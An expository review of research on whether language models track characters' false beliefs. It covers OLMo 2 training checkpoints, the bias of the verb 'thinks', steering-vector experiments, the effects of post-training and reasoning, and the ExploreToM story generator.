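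The families also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison doesn't prove that Pythia did worse only because it was trained on less text. The checkpoints make that explanation more plausible. On the appendix's figures, OLMo 2 7B's score was only just settling above chance when the model had been trained on as much text as Pythia was in total. Pythia's training may have stopped too early. Training Pythia 12B on several trillion more tokens would test this.

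Trott and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on size. They found that 14 of 41 finished models were sensitive to what the character knew. For each model, they tested whether including the character's knowledge state improved predictions of the model's log-odds, using a stricter significance threshold because they ran 41 tests. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. Versions of OLMo 2 13B were the most accurate, at up to 74.5 per cent.

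The 8 points are an average, and larger models don't always score higher. OLMo 2 32B scored lower than the best model, OLMo 2 13B, despite being more than twice as large. The researchers also tested seven more models, most of them with at least 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to the knowledge state, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4 per cent, so none beat OLMo 2 13B. These results don't show how the far larger closed models of 2026 would do on the same passages.

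In the same analysis, the number of training tokens made no significant difference, which seems to contradict Rivière and colleagues. The two studies fitted different equations. Rivière and colleagues allowed the effect of text to depend on size:

accuracy = a + b · size + c · tokens + d · size · tokens

In this equation, each additional unit of tokens changes accuracy by c + d · size. The estimate of d was clearly positive, so larger models gain more from additional text. Trott and colleagues left out the d term, so they estimated a single effect of text for models of all sizes. If small models gain nothing and large ones gain a lot, the average effect can easily be too small to detect in 41 models.

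Their data were also less suited to the question. Each finished model contributes only one token count, and models from the same family were often trained on similar amounts of text, so the count partly reflects which family a model belongs to. Checkpoints vary the amount of text while the architecture stays the same. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, so early and late checkpoints differ in more than the amount of text. Checkpoints are still the better evidence here, and the null result is no reason to think that the amount of text doesn't matter.

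### Facts before beliefs

To work out what David believes, a reader first has to know what happened to the wine. Psychologists call a representation of such plain facts a situation model. Rivière and colleagues tested for one by giving OLMo 2 13B the same stories with new final sentences. For the wine story, these would be:

- At the start of the story, David put the wine in the
- At the end of the story, the wine was in the
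- The person who moved the wine to the fridge was
- The person who put the wine in the garage was

The model learned to complete the first three well. It generally improved on them earlier in training than on beliefs, and reached higher accuracy. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking facts. We would also expect it if facts were easier and the two abilities were unrelated, so the order alone doesn't show that one depends on the other.

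On the fourth sentence, the model tended to answer "Marta" throughout pretraining, although David had put the wine in the garage. Rewording the sentences so that they differed only in the name of the place did not change this. The model could thus often say where David would think the wine was while misidentifying who had put it there, which is hard to reconcile with a coherent understanding of the story.

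The model also did badly on Marta's beliefs. She moves the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge, but when the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the model gave the garage the higher probability. The only other model with this error pattern was the smallest Pythia, which has about a thousandth as many parameters. What David had seen also affected the answer about Marta. In the researchers' statistical model, David's absence multiplied the odds of the garage over the fridge by about two and a half, and the word "thinks" multiplied them by about nine.

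One reading is that OLMo 2 13B represents that someone in the story is wrong about the wine, without firmly linking the mistake to David. That would be enough for many of the 192 passages, which include no question about Marta. It would also fit the earlier finding that OLMo-2-7B answers almost perfectly when a text states Anna's belief outright, because those texts have no other believer to confuse her with. A direct check would be to look inside OLMo 2 for the character numbers that Llama-3-70B uses, but no one has done this yet.

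### A sudden rise or a threshold?

Near the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 13B suddenly got better at false-belief passages that end with an action. At the same time, it suddenly got worse at true-belief passages that end with "thinks". It is tempting to see the first change as the moment when the ability arrived, but the scoring rule can produce both changes without any improvement in tracking beliefs. Suppose that training adds 1 to the log-odds of every passage, making the original place twice as probable relative to the new one. The numbers are again invented:

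| Passage | Log-odds before | Scored | Log-odds after | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +1 | correct | +2 | correct |
| False belief, "goes to get" | −0.5 | wrong | +0.5 | correct |
| True belief, "thinks" | −0.5 | correct | +0.5 | wrong |
| True belief, "goes to get" | −2 | correct | −1 | correct |

Accuracy jumps from 50 to 100 per cent on false beliefs and drops from 100 to 50 per cent on true beliefs. But the model's sensitivity to the knowledge state, measured as the difference between the false-belief and true-belief averages, is 1.5 both before and after this change. Plotting this difference for every checkpoint would show more clearly than accuracy when a model starts to track beliefs.

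This is a special case of a well-known objection that Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo raised in 2023. They argued that many abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly only because of how they are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that a model's probability of answering correctly can rise smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays flat and then jumps. Most of the curves the three researchers examined became smooth when they used continuous measures.

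Rivière and colleagues also plotted the log-odds, which are continuous. These changed abruptly near the end of training too, so the threshold doesn't account for the whole jump. The sudden change in the 13B model may reflect a growing preference for the original place rather than a better ability to track who knows what.

Other researchers have found abrupt changes on continuous measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, the researchers used the probability of the right option and the Brier score:

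Brier score = average over questions of Σ (y − p)²

The sum runs over the answer options, p is the probability that the model gives an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. All three measures began to improve only after the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* likewise reports several continuous measures changing at the same moment.

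Researchers also do not agree on what counts as a sudden rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Under the criterion that Schaeffer and colleagues used, this would not count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20 to 90 per cent a leap.

Chance may also affect when the ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on artificial tasks and found that individual curves could jump abruptly while the distribution of results over many runs changed gradually. One run can make the jump while another that differs only in its random starting point does not. The studies of OLMo 2 follow a single training run for each size, so the point at which the 13B model changed might be different if someone trained it again.

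### How a network can learn to look things up

The lookbacks in Llama-3-70B require a network to store a value next to an address and fetch it later. Nothing in a transformer's design tells it to do this. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, watched a network learn something similar from scratch. They trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs, each with 16 lines of assignments and a final query. A shortened example is

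k = 2
b = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:

The last line is a query for the value of w. To find it, the network has to trace w to j, j to k and k to 2, while ignoring b. The real programs required up to four such steps and contained many irrelevant variables.

The network learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the network learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because the procedure for generating programs favoured long chains, and the number at the start of a long chain tends to appear early. Much later, accuracy jumped again, to 99 per cent, and eventually exceeded 99.9 per cent on programs the network had never seen.

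The researchers used interchange interventions to find out what had changed. They ran the network on a program but inserted activations from a copy with a different starting number. They could then follow that number as attention heads passed it along the chain, layer by layer. One head took part in both the second and the third step, which suggests a reusable procedure rather than a separate solution for each length of chain. The network stored numbers and variable names in separate subspaces, and swapping the activations in these subspaces changed the answer as predicted in 92 and 87 per cent of cases respectively.

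The network kept its first shortcut after it learned the general, step-by-step method. If the answer was on the first line, the number still passed directly to the end of the program, and interventions on this route still worked more than 80 per cent of the time at the end of training. The network used the step-by-step method only where the shortcut would have failed.

This matters for the dispute about memorised patterns because it shows how one network can contain both a general procedure and a crude rule. A language model could have learned early on that people in stories look where they left things, and later learned to check what each person saw. On a story that resembles the classic test, it might still apply the old rule, which could explain Claude's mistake about Adu's flower. But this is only an analogy, because the network was tiny and was trained only on artificial programs, each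 of which had an answer it could compute exactly.

Learning to bind values to names is evidently not enough to track beliefs. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined. Pythia-2.8b also used largely the same directions for beliefs, hypotheticals and the past. Pythia can therefore represent that someone believes a cup is blue when it is actually red, if the text states both. But even with 12 billion parameters, it fails the wine story. It may be unable to infer what David missed from the fact that he was out, and this inference could be what takes trillions of tokens to learn. The obvious next experiment would be to track this inference across OLMo 2's checkpoints.

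### Does post-training teach cooperation?

Pretraining only rewards a model for predicting text. Post-training also rewards it for being useful to someone, which might encourage it to take that person's perspective into account. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) proposed this idea after comparing four base models and seven instruction-tuned ones with children aged seven to ten. The tests included Sally-Anne stories, stories about lies and sarcasm, and questions about what one person believes that another believes. Averaged over all tests, no base model reached the children's level, but several of the larger instruction-tuned models did.

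The researchers compared instruction tuning to growing up among people who reward cooperative communication and punish uncooperative communication. A child learns to consider what a listener knows because conversations go better that way, and a model might learn the same thing from human ratings.

Their results can't show whether this is true. Most of the base and tuned models were different models, so they differed in much more than tuning. The researchers tested Falcon-7B in both forms, and the tuned version got every second-order question wrong. The tasks also differed, since tuned models answered the same questions as the children while base models completed sentences. When asked to explain an answer, base models received the correct one in the prompt because their replies were too often unusable. Most base models beat the younger children on the plain Sally-Anne test, so their low average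 could reflect trouble with long prompts and unfamiliar formats as much as difficulty reasoning about mental states.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested the hypothesis with the same sentence completions for every model. Across 17 models from six families, instruction tuning improved accuracy overall and partly corrected the weakness on false beliefs in sentences that describe an action. In OLMo 2, the gains on false beliefs came mainly from the first two stages of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Rivière and colleagues found the same improvement in OLMo 2 13B.

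Accuracy on true beliefs hardly changed in most of the OLMo 2 models, so these gains don't come only from answering with the original place more often. The exception is the 32B model, which became clearly worse at true beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that it had learned the usual plot so well that further training couldn't change the pattern.

Trott and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit of instruction tuning across their 41 models. To check whether sentence completion puts tuned models at a disadvantage, they also rephrased the task as a question in each model's chat format. This raised the average for 21 tuned models only from 59.4 to 62 per cent, and the best models didn't improve. The modest benefit that Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe varies with the type of passage, so it could easily disappear in an average over all passages and model families.

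Together, these studies support a weaker version of the hypothesis, that post-training can make models somewhat better at using information about what a character knows. None shows that rewards for cooperation cause the improvement, because post-training also exposes a model to more questions and answers of every kind. A better test would be to train copies of one base model on the same number of instructions, but give only some copies instructions that require attention to what the user knows.

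### Does training to reason help?

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that models trained to reason step by step did better overall than base models, mainly because they improved on false beliefs after the word "thinks". The reasoning models had more difficulty with false beliefs after an action and were less accurate on true beliefs. They conclude that this training makes models specialize in one kind of passage at the expense of the others. The estimates are imprecise because the reasoning models came from only two families, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3.

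de Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by testing Claude with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. On the five altered stories that the leading models could mostly handle, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 per cent without it. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that he believes the box contains shoes. Asked why, it corrected itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it more reliable, rather than adding something new.

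*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four others on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse on ToMATO, which is based on conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which has questions about beliefs up to four levels deep. There, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 from the lowest setting to the highest reduced its accuracy from 83.8 to 69.3 per cent.

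These studies measured different things:

| Study | What it compares | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions | the probability of the next word |
| de Haan and colleagues | Claude with reasoning on and off | a written answer and explanation, graded from 0 to 2 |
| Gong and colleagues | reasoning models and others, and more or less reasoning | a choice from a list, usually after written reasoning |

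Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of "garage" or "fridge" immediately after the story, before their reasoning models could write any reasoning. Their results therefore show how the training affected a model's immediate response. de Haan and colleagues kept the model the same and varied whether it could reason before answering. The two sets of results are compatible, since the training might strengthen a stock response to the word "thinks" and written reasoning might then correct it. The evidence for that correction comes from one model, Claude, and a handful of stories, and Claude has been through the training even when its reasoning is switched off.

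Whether reasoning seems to help also depends on whether a test includes true beliefs. de Haan and colleagues reuse results from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), including these for two OpenAI models on reworded Sally-Anne stories, in per cent:

| Model | Reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | low | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
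| o3-mini | medium | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini | high | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1 | low | 98.5 | 37.0 | 67.8 |
| o1 | medium | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 |
| o1 | high | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

As o3-mini reasoned more, it became more inclined to attribute a false belief to everyone. Its score on false-belief stories rose from mediocre to nearly perfect, but its average across true-belief and false-belief stories didn't change, so a test with only false-belief stories would have wrongly suggested that it had improved overall. When o1 reasoned more, it did better on true-belief stories and about the same on false-belief ones. Reasoning can strengthen the tendency to attribute false beliefs in one model and weaken it in another from the same company. Both models are old, and newer ones may not behave like either.

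Gong and colleagues explain o3's decline differently. They argue that long reasoning tends to go wrong on hard questions about beliefs, and that reasoning models match the listed options to the story instead of deducing the answer. Removing the options did improve the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B on HiToM. With its reasoning limited to 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent with its ordinary reasoning and 55.8 per cent with none.

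The limit on output length may explain part of this. Wherever they could, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM are concentrated at that length. If the limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, some replies may have been cut off before the answer. A model that had to stop at 1,500 tokens and answer would then naturally do better. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would show how much of the decline is due to reasoning too long and how much to being cut off.

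## What models learn from verbs such as "think"

The sentences "David goes to get the wine from the" and "David thinks the wine is in the" should have the same ending, since neither adds anything about what David saw. But many models are more likely to answer with the wine's original location when the sentence uses "thinks". This is the clearest known case of a pattern in how people use words affecting how models answer questions about beliefs.

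### Why "thinks" hints at a mistake

"Know" is a factive verb, so "Jane knows that Bill bought bread" presupposes that Bill bought bread. "Think" is non-factive. According to *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), verbs such as "think", "believe", "claim" and "hope" entail neither that what follows is true nor that it is false. Verbs that entail falsity seem to be rare. Sander (2025) argues in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives* that the German verb "wähnen" was one, at least as the philosopher Gottlob Frege and his contemporaries used it.

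"Think" can still suggest that something is false. Leahy (2014), in *Counterfactual Antipresuppositions and Local Maximize Presupposition*, gives the example of a man who explains why Betty won't kiss him: "She thinks I have a girlfriend." Listeners conclude that he has no girlfriend, although he never says so. The linguist Emmanuel Chemla explained such inferences in 2008. "Know" presupposes that what follows is true and "think" does not, so choosing "think" when "know" was available suggests that the presupposition would have been wrong. Linguists call this an anti-presupposition. If p stands for "I have a girlfriend", the listener's reasoning goes as follows:

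1. He avoided "knows", so either he doesn't believe p or he doesn't expect people to take his word for it.
2. He does expect people to take his word about his own love life, so he doesn't believe p.
3. He must have an opinion on the matter, so he believes that p is false.
4. He is a reliable source on it, so p is false.

The inference fails if any of these assumptions is false. In another of Leahy's examples, Sue looks through her purse and says "I think I have a quarter in here somewhere". She has no firm opinion, so the third step fails. Rouillard and Schwarz, in *Presuppositional implicatures*, compare "John believes that I have a sister" with "John believes that Mary has a sister". The first suggests that the speaker has no sister, but the second suggests little about whether Mary has one, because the speaker may not know her family.

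A story's narrator is usually perfectly reliable, so the inference should be especially strong in stories. In the wine story, the narrator has already told the reader where the wine is. Rouillard and Schwarz mark "Mary believes that 2+2=4" as odd, because everyone knows it is true and "knows" would be the natural verb. "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" is odd for the same reason if David has just watched Marta put it there. Yet the 192-passage test counts this sentence as the correct answer.

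### One word with opposite effects

When Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B, replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" raised accuracy on false beliefs from 54 to 94 per cent and lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 90 to 19 per cent. (They write in one sentence that the explicit "thinks" wording hurts performance on false beliefs, but their table shows the opposite.) Across all 17 models in the study, the wording's effect on the odds of a correct answer differed about eightfold between false and true beliefs.

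A very simple rule could produce such a crossover. Suppose a model has learned only that "thinks" means "is mistaken", and after any other verb it names the object's real location. After "thinks", it would score 100 per cent on false beliefs and 0 per cent on true beliefs. After "goes to get", the scores would be reversed. It would average 50 per cent without ever using what David saw.

To compare this rule with the data, it helps to convert accuracy into the percentage of passages in which a model favours the original place:

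| Final sentence | Did David see the move? | Rule only | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinks" | no | 100 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| "thinks" | yes | 100 | 31 | 81 | 65 |
| "goes to get" | no | 0 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| "goes to get" | yes | 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |

The rule nearly matches the 13B model's results after "thinks", but it can't explain the results after "goes to get", where the model favours the original place in 54 per cent of passages when David missed the move and 10 per cent when he saw it. The difference is even larger for the 32B model. Both models use information about what David saw, but the verb also affects their answers.

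A simple equation for the log-odds of the original place can describe both influences:

log-odds = a + b · (David missed the move) + c · (the sentence says "thinks")

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The simple rule has b = 0, and a model that ignored the verb would have c = 0. Describing the larger OLMo 2 models requires both terms.

The equation also helps to explain why the 7B model seems to use what David saw only after "thinks". After "goes to get", the model favours the new place so strongly that David's absence hardly ever changes the answer. The word "thinks" weakens this preference, so what David saw can change the answer. A low score in one row therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks information about what David saw.

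### Adding and subtracting "thinks" inside the network

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether they could produce the effect of the verb without changing the text. They used OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which showed an especially large gap between the two wordings. Each of the twelve scenarios provides eight pairs of passages that differ only in the final sentence. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of both passages in a pair and subtracted one from the other. For the wine story, the steering vector is

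v = average over the other eleven scenarios of [ h("thinks") − h("goes to get") ]

where h is the activation vector at the chosen layer. Leaving out the wine story ensures that the vector contains nothing about wine, garages or fridges. The researchers then ran the model on the wine passages while adding this "think" vector to its activations or subtracting it. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the clearest effects at layers 10 to 12. Accuracy changed as follows:

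| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | higher | lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | lower | lower |
| True belief, "goes to get" | lower | higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | higher |

Most of these results are what we would expect if the vector pushes the model towards the original place. The exception is that adding it to false-belief passages with "thinks" lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that adding the vector to passages that already contained "thinks" was redundant and disruptive, since the model was already near its maximum there. Disruption alone can't explain all the results in the table, because adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects on the passages with "goes to get".

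The name "think" vector is somewhat misleading because the two final sentences differ in more than the verb. David can only get the wine from where it actually is, so "goes to get the wine from the" may itself favour the real location. Both the vector and the crossover could therefore reflect a combination of "thinks" favouring the original place and "get" favouring the new one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is based on two verbs and suggest adding others, such as "believe" and "assume". Testing "looks for the wine in the" would also help, because David can look for the wine where it isn't.

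### People show the same bias

The tendency to name the original place after "thinks" first appeared in GPT-3. Trott and colleagues then looked for it in 41 open models and in existing answers from 613 people, who had each completed one passage. People's odds of naming the original place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after the description of an action. This effect was at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

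By contrast, what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain the average person's response to the verb, but not their response to what the character saw. They suggest that the verb's association with false beliefs may be a convention that readers can learn from text. Working out what David knows may require a representation of the whole situation, which could be harder to learn from text.

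People and models could show effects of the same size for different reasons. People might work through something like Chemla's reasoning each time, while a model might learn only the resulting pattern from text that people wrote. The percentile also depends on which models are in the sample. The 41 models include small ones that hardly respond to the story, and the verb had a stronger effect in larger models. In OLMo 2 13B, "thinks" multiplies the odds of the original place by about 15 across Kouwenhoven and colleagues' true-belief and false-belief passages combined. The best models on this test may therefore be much more biased than people, even though the typical model is not.

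### A shortcut or a reasonable inference?

If the effect is a shortcut, the word "thinks" triggers a stock answer and overrides what the story says about David. If it is a reasonable inference, the model treats the narrator's choice of verb as evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment that such an inference would justify:

c = log₂( p("thinks" | the belief is false) / p("thinks" | the belief is true) )

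Suppose, for illustration, that writers use "thinks" in 80 per cent of their reports of false beliefs but in only 20 per cent of their reports of true beliefs. The ratio is 4, so a reader who sees "thinks" should add 2 to the log-odds of the original place. This inference needn't cause mistakes. If the reader is confident that David saw the move and starts from log-odds of −5, the verb raises them only to −3, and the fridge remains eight times as probable as the garage.

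The human results support the view that the verb carries real information. The models kept using what David saw, which also counts against a pure shortcut. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that the crossover doesn't show that the models lack theory of mind, because the verb and familiar story patterns could help or interfere with genuine reasoning.

But OLMo 2 13B gives the verb too much weight. It favours the original place in 81 per cent of passages in which David watched the move. Rivière and colleagues found that it favours the garage even after "Marta thinks", although Marta moved the wine herself. This is the strongest evidence for a shortcut, because an odd choice of verb shouldn't outweigh such a clear sign that she knows where the wine is. Rivière and colleagues don't report how people complete these sentences, so people may make the same mistake.

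Most plausibly, the model has learned a real convention but applies it too strongly and with too little regard for context. A more direct test would vary how much the narrator knows. If the narrator wasn't there and has no idea where the wine is, "thinks" is weak evidence of whether David is right, just as "John believes that Mary has a sister" is weak evidence of whether she has one. A model that infers something from the speaker's choice of words should then respond less to the verb, whereas one that relies on a stock association with the word would respond as strongly as before.

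### What this means for studies of circuits

The main interventions on belief mechanisms use prompts with verbs that name a mental state. The lookback experiments use questions about what Carla believes the cup contains, and Steele and colleagues use sentences such as "Anna thinks the cup is". If the verb itself changes which answer a model is more likely to give, some of the mechanisms found in these studies could be for handling the verb.

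This concern is most serious for the router that selects between belief and fact. In the texts used to find it, Anna's belief always differs from reality, so a rule such as "after 'thinks', name the colour that is not the real one" would always give the right answer. The router also works with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't just detecting one particular word. But these expressions are non-factive too, so it could still be responding to non-factive wording in general.

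Other results make it unlikely that the models merely treat "thinks" as a sign of error. In the stories about two painters, Carol sometimes sees only the last coat of paint, so her belief about the colour is true. The 7-billion-parameter models answered correctly whichever painter she saw. Steele and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini texts that state a character's belief about an object's colour and then describe someone repainting it. The model gave the new colour in 91 per cent of cases when the character saw the repainting, and the old one in 84 per cent when the character didn't. The lookback stories contain no mistaken characters, so a bias towards false beliefs can't explain why Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about them correctly.

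These texts plainly state who saw what, often just before the question. In the wine story, the model has to use an event from several sentences earlier, before David went out for snacks. The verb may have more influence when the evidence about what David knows is harder to use.

A bigger gap is that the circuit studies don't show how models predict actions. OLMo 2 7B has the router but fails nearly all false-belief passages that end with an action. Evidently, a model can have a working mechanism for reporting beliefs and not use it to predict what someone will do.

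Researchers could test this by copying the router for belief from a sentence with "thinks" into "David goes to get the wine from the". If the answer changes from "fridge" to "garage", the model has the information about David's belief but doesn't normally select it when predicting actions. If the answer stays the same, the router may work only for sentences that name a mental state. Measuring the angle between the router and the "think" vector in the same model would also be useful, since both affect activations at the last token.

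### What nobody has counted

Models plausibly learned this bias from text, but this is an inference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the OLMo training data, including about 437,000 post-training samples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, but only for copies of the test. Neither they nor Trott and colleagues counted how often "thinks" introduces something false. Trott and colleagues argue only that a model could learn the association if "X thinks P" often appears where P is uncertain or false, and if the model can also tell how likely P is to be true. The second condition would fit the fact that the effect appears late in the training of OLMo 2 13B.

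Counting would be harder than searching for a phrase, because someone would have to judge from the surrounding text whether each reported belief is true. They would also have to separate "she thinks" from "I think", since a person who says "I think it's raining" is expressing uncertainty, not reporting a mistake. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could sample sentences with "thinks" and "knows", classify the beliefs as true, false or undecided, and estimate the ratio in the formula above. They could then check whether the model's bias is larger than the text justifies.

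Even a high ratio would not show where the bias came from. The models may have learned it from how people use "think" in all kinds of writing, or mainly from copies of the Sally-Anne story, in which the person who "thinks" something is nearly always wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose pretraining models on text without the standard false-belief stories. If the bias remained, ordinary uses of the verb would be the more likely source.

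## How the variety of training data affects the ability

A model could learn to name the wine's original place from many copies of the Sally-Anne story, or from all the other writing in which people are lied to, mistaken or out of the room. It can handle copies of one story by remembering the answer, but no single answer fits a wide range of situations, so varied writing makes it useful to work out who knows what.

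Three properties of training data are easy to confuse. Quantity is the number of tokens. Variety, or dataset diversity, is how many different situations, story structures, wordings and kinds of agent those tokens contain. Direct exposure is how much of the text has the same format as the test. A larger collection of web pages usually has more of all three, so comparing ordinary models can't separate their effects.

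### When a general procedure is cheaper than a list

Suppose a network needs s units of its capacity to store the answer to one type of story, and G units for a procedure that works out the answer to any type. With N types of story in the training data, the costs are

cost of storing answers = N · s

cost of the procedure = G

The procedure uses less capacity than stored answers once the number of story types, N, exceeds G/s, where G is the capacity the procedure uses and s is the capacity each stored answer uses. If the procedure uses as much capacity as a thousand stored answers, a network trained on twelve types of story gains little by learning it, however often it reads them, because repetition adds text without increasing N.

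Training doesn't explicitly make this comparison, but Allan Raventós and colleagues found a similar switch in a controlled experiment in 2023. They trained small transformers on sequences of inputs x and outputs y. Each sequence had a hidden rule, a list of weights w, and each output was the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise. The network saw several examples and had to predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different rules in training while keeping the amount of training the same.

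There are two good ways to solve such puzzles. A network that has memorised the training rules w₁, w₂ and so on can average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ ∝ exp( −Σ (y − wᵢ·x)² / 2σ² )

Here σ² is the variance of the noise. The alternative is to estimate the weights directly from the examples, with no list of rules:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Statisticians call this ridge regression. With few rules in training, the networks behaved like the first formula and failed on new rules. With a number of rules on the order of ten thousand, they switched to behaving like the second and could solve puzzles whose rules they had never encountered.

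*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains such switches as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. The same trade-off explains why some networks generalise at first and drift towards memorising as training goes on. This drift takes longer when the tasks are more varied. More training on a narrow set of stories could therefore make a model worse at new ones.

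Number puzzles are very different from stories, and nobody knows how many types of story a model would have to train on before tracking beliefs became worthwhile. It is also unclear what counts as one type. Replacing the wine with keys leaves almost the same task, but having someone watch through a keyhole changes who knows what.

### An early observer network

The idea that a network can learn to model minds from varied training data predates today's chatbots. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict what artificial agents would do next as they moved around small grid worlds. One part of the network summarised how an agent had behaved in earlier episodes, another summarised the current episode, and a third combined the two summaries into a prediction.

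The observer's predictions about a new agent depended on the agents it was trained on. An observer trained only on agents that nearly always repeat the same action needed just one move from a new agent to predict that it would do the same. An observer trained on a mixture of predictable and erratic agents used the new agent's first few moves to infer which kind it was.

The researchers also built a version of the false-belief task. Some agents could see only nearby squares, and objects occasionally changed places out of their sight. The observer learned to predict that such an agent would head for where its preferred object used to be, even without any labels for beliefs.

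This shows that a network can learn to model something like false beliefs from behaviour alone. But the observer was built to separate lasting character from current state, which a language model is not, and it never encountered a new kind of world. Its training data also showed only agents acting, while the useful passages in a language model's training data are scattered among large amounts of recipes, news and code.

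### A program that writes stories about beliefs

If ordinary text contains too few useful passages, researchers can create them. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates stories with questions and reliable answers. It works in four steps.

1. A language model proposes a setting: people, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation. It chooses them together, which avoids odd combinations such as an apple in a bottle.
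2. A program combines actions into a plot. People can enter or leave a room, move or alter an object, and talk in private or in front of everyone.
3. A search looks for plots that a chosen model gets wrong.
4. A language model turns the plot into natural prose, one action at a time, and a second check discards versions that change what anyone knows.

The second step makes the answers reliable because a program works them out without a language model. Each action is a function that takes the state of the story and returns a new one, including what each person believes and what they believe about one another's beliefs. When Beth salts the apple in front of Anne, the program records that the apple is salted, that both know it, and that each knows the other knows. If Charles was in the garden, the program leaves his record unchanged.

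Someone had to write these rules by hand, but one rule can cover many events. Peeling an apple and coating it in chocolate both change something visible, so they affect beliefs in the same way. Poisoning the apple changes something invisible, so a person who comes in later will not notice. The program can also add a secret observer, or someone who is in the room but looking at a phone.

To find hard plots, the researchers used A*, a standard search method. It extends the partial stories with the lowest value of

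f(story) = g(story) + h(story)

Here g is the share of questions about the story that the target model answers correctly, and h is small if random continuations often meet the user's requirements, such as having three people and four important actions. The search therefore favours stories that are difficult for the model and likely to meet those requirements.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered none of the questions correctly in its worst category, and GPT-4o's lowest score was 9 per cent. These figures exaggerate the models' weakness, because the search selected stories that led the models to make mistakes and these were the worst of 18 categories. On a random sample of questions from the stories designed to be hard for each model, Llama got 57 per cent right and GPT-4o 61 per cent. Generating many stories without the search and keeping the hardest produced a set that was only two percentage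 points easier, so the search itself made little difference.

### What ExploreToM's stories taught a small model

Sclar and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 79,700 questions and answers about the stories, both as bare plots and as natural prose, and tested it on five existing benchmarks. Scores are percentages, except for OpenToM, which uses F1 scores between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Before | After |
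|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | template stories about moved objects | 68 | 95 |
| Hi-ToM | template stories with beliefs about beliefs | 30 | 59 |
| BigToM | varied stories written by a language model | 75 | 81 |
| OpenToM | longer stories written by a language model | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | conversations that people join and leave | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 27-point gain on ToMi, the paper's best-known result, isn't clear evidence that the model learned something general. In ToMi's plots, characters only enter, leave or move an object to another container. ExploreToM includes all three actions, and the researchers describe its stories as a conceptual superset of earlier work, so the model had in effect practised harder versions of the test. Hi-ToM, where the model gained 29 points, is nearly as close to the training data, since it adds only a conversation at the end of the story.

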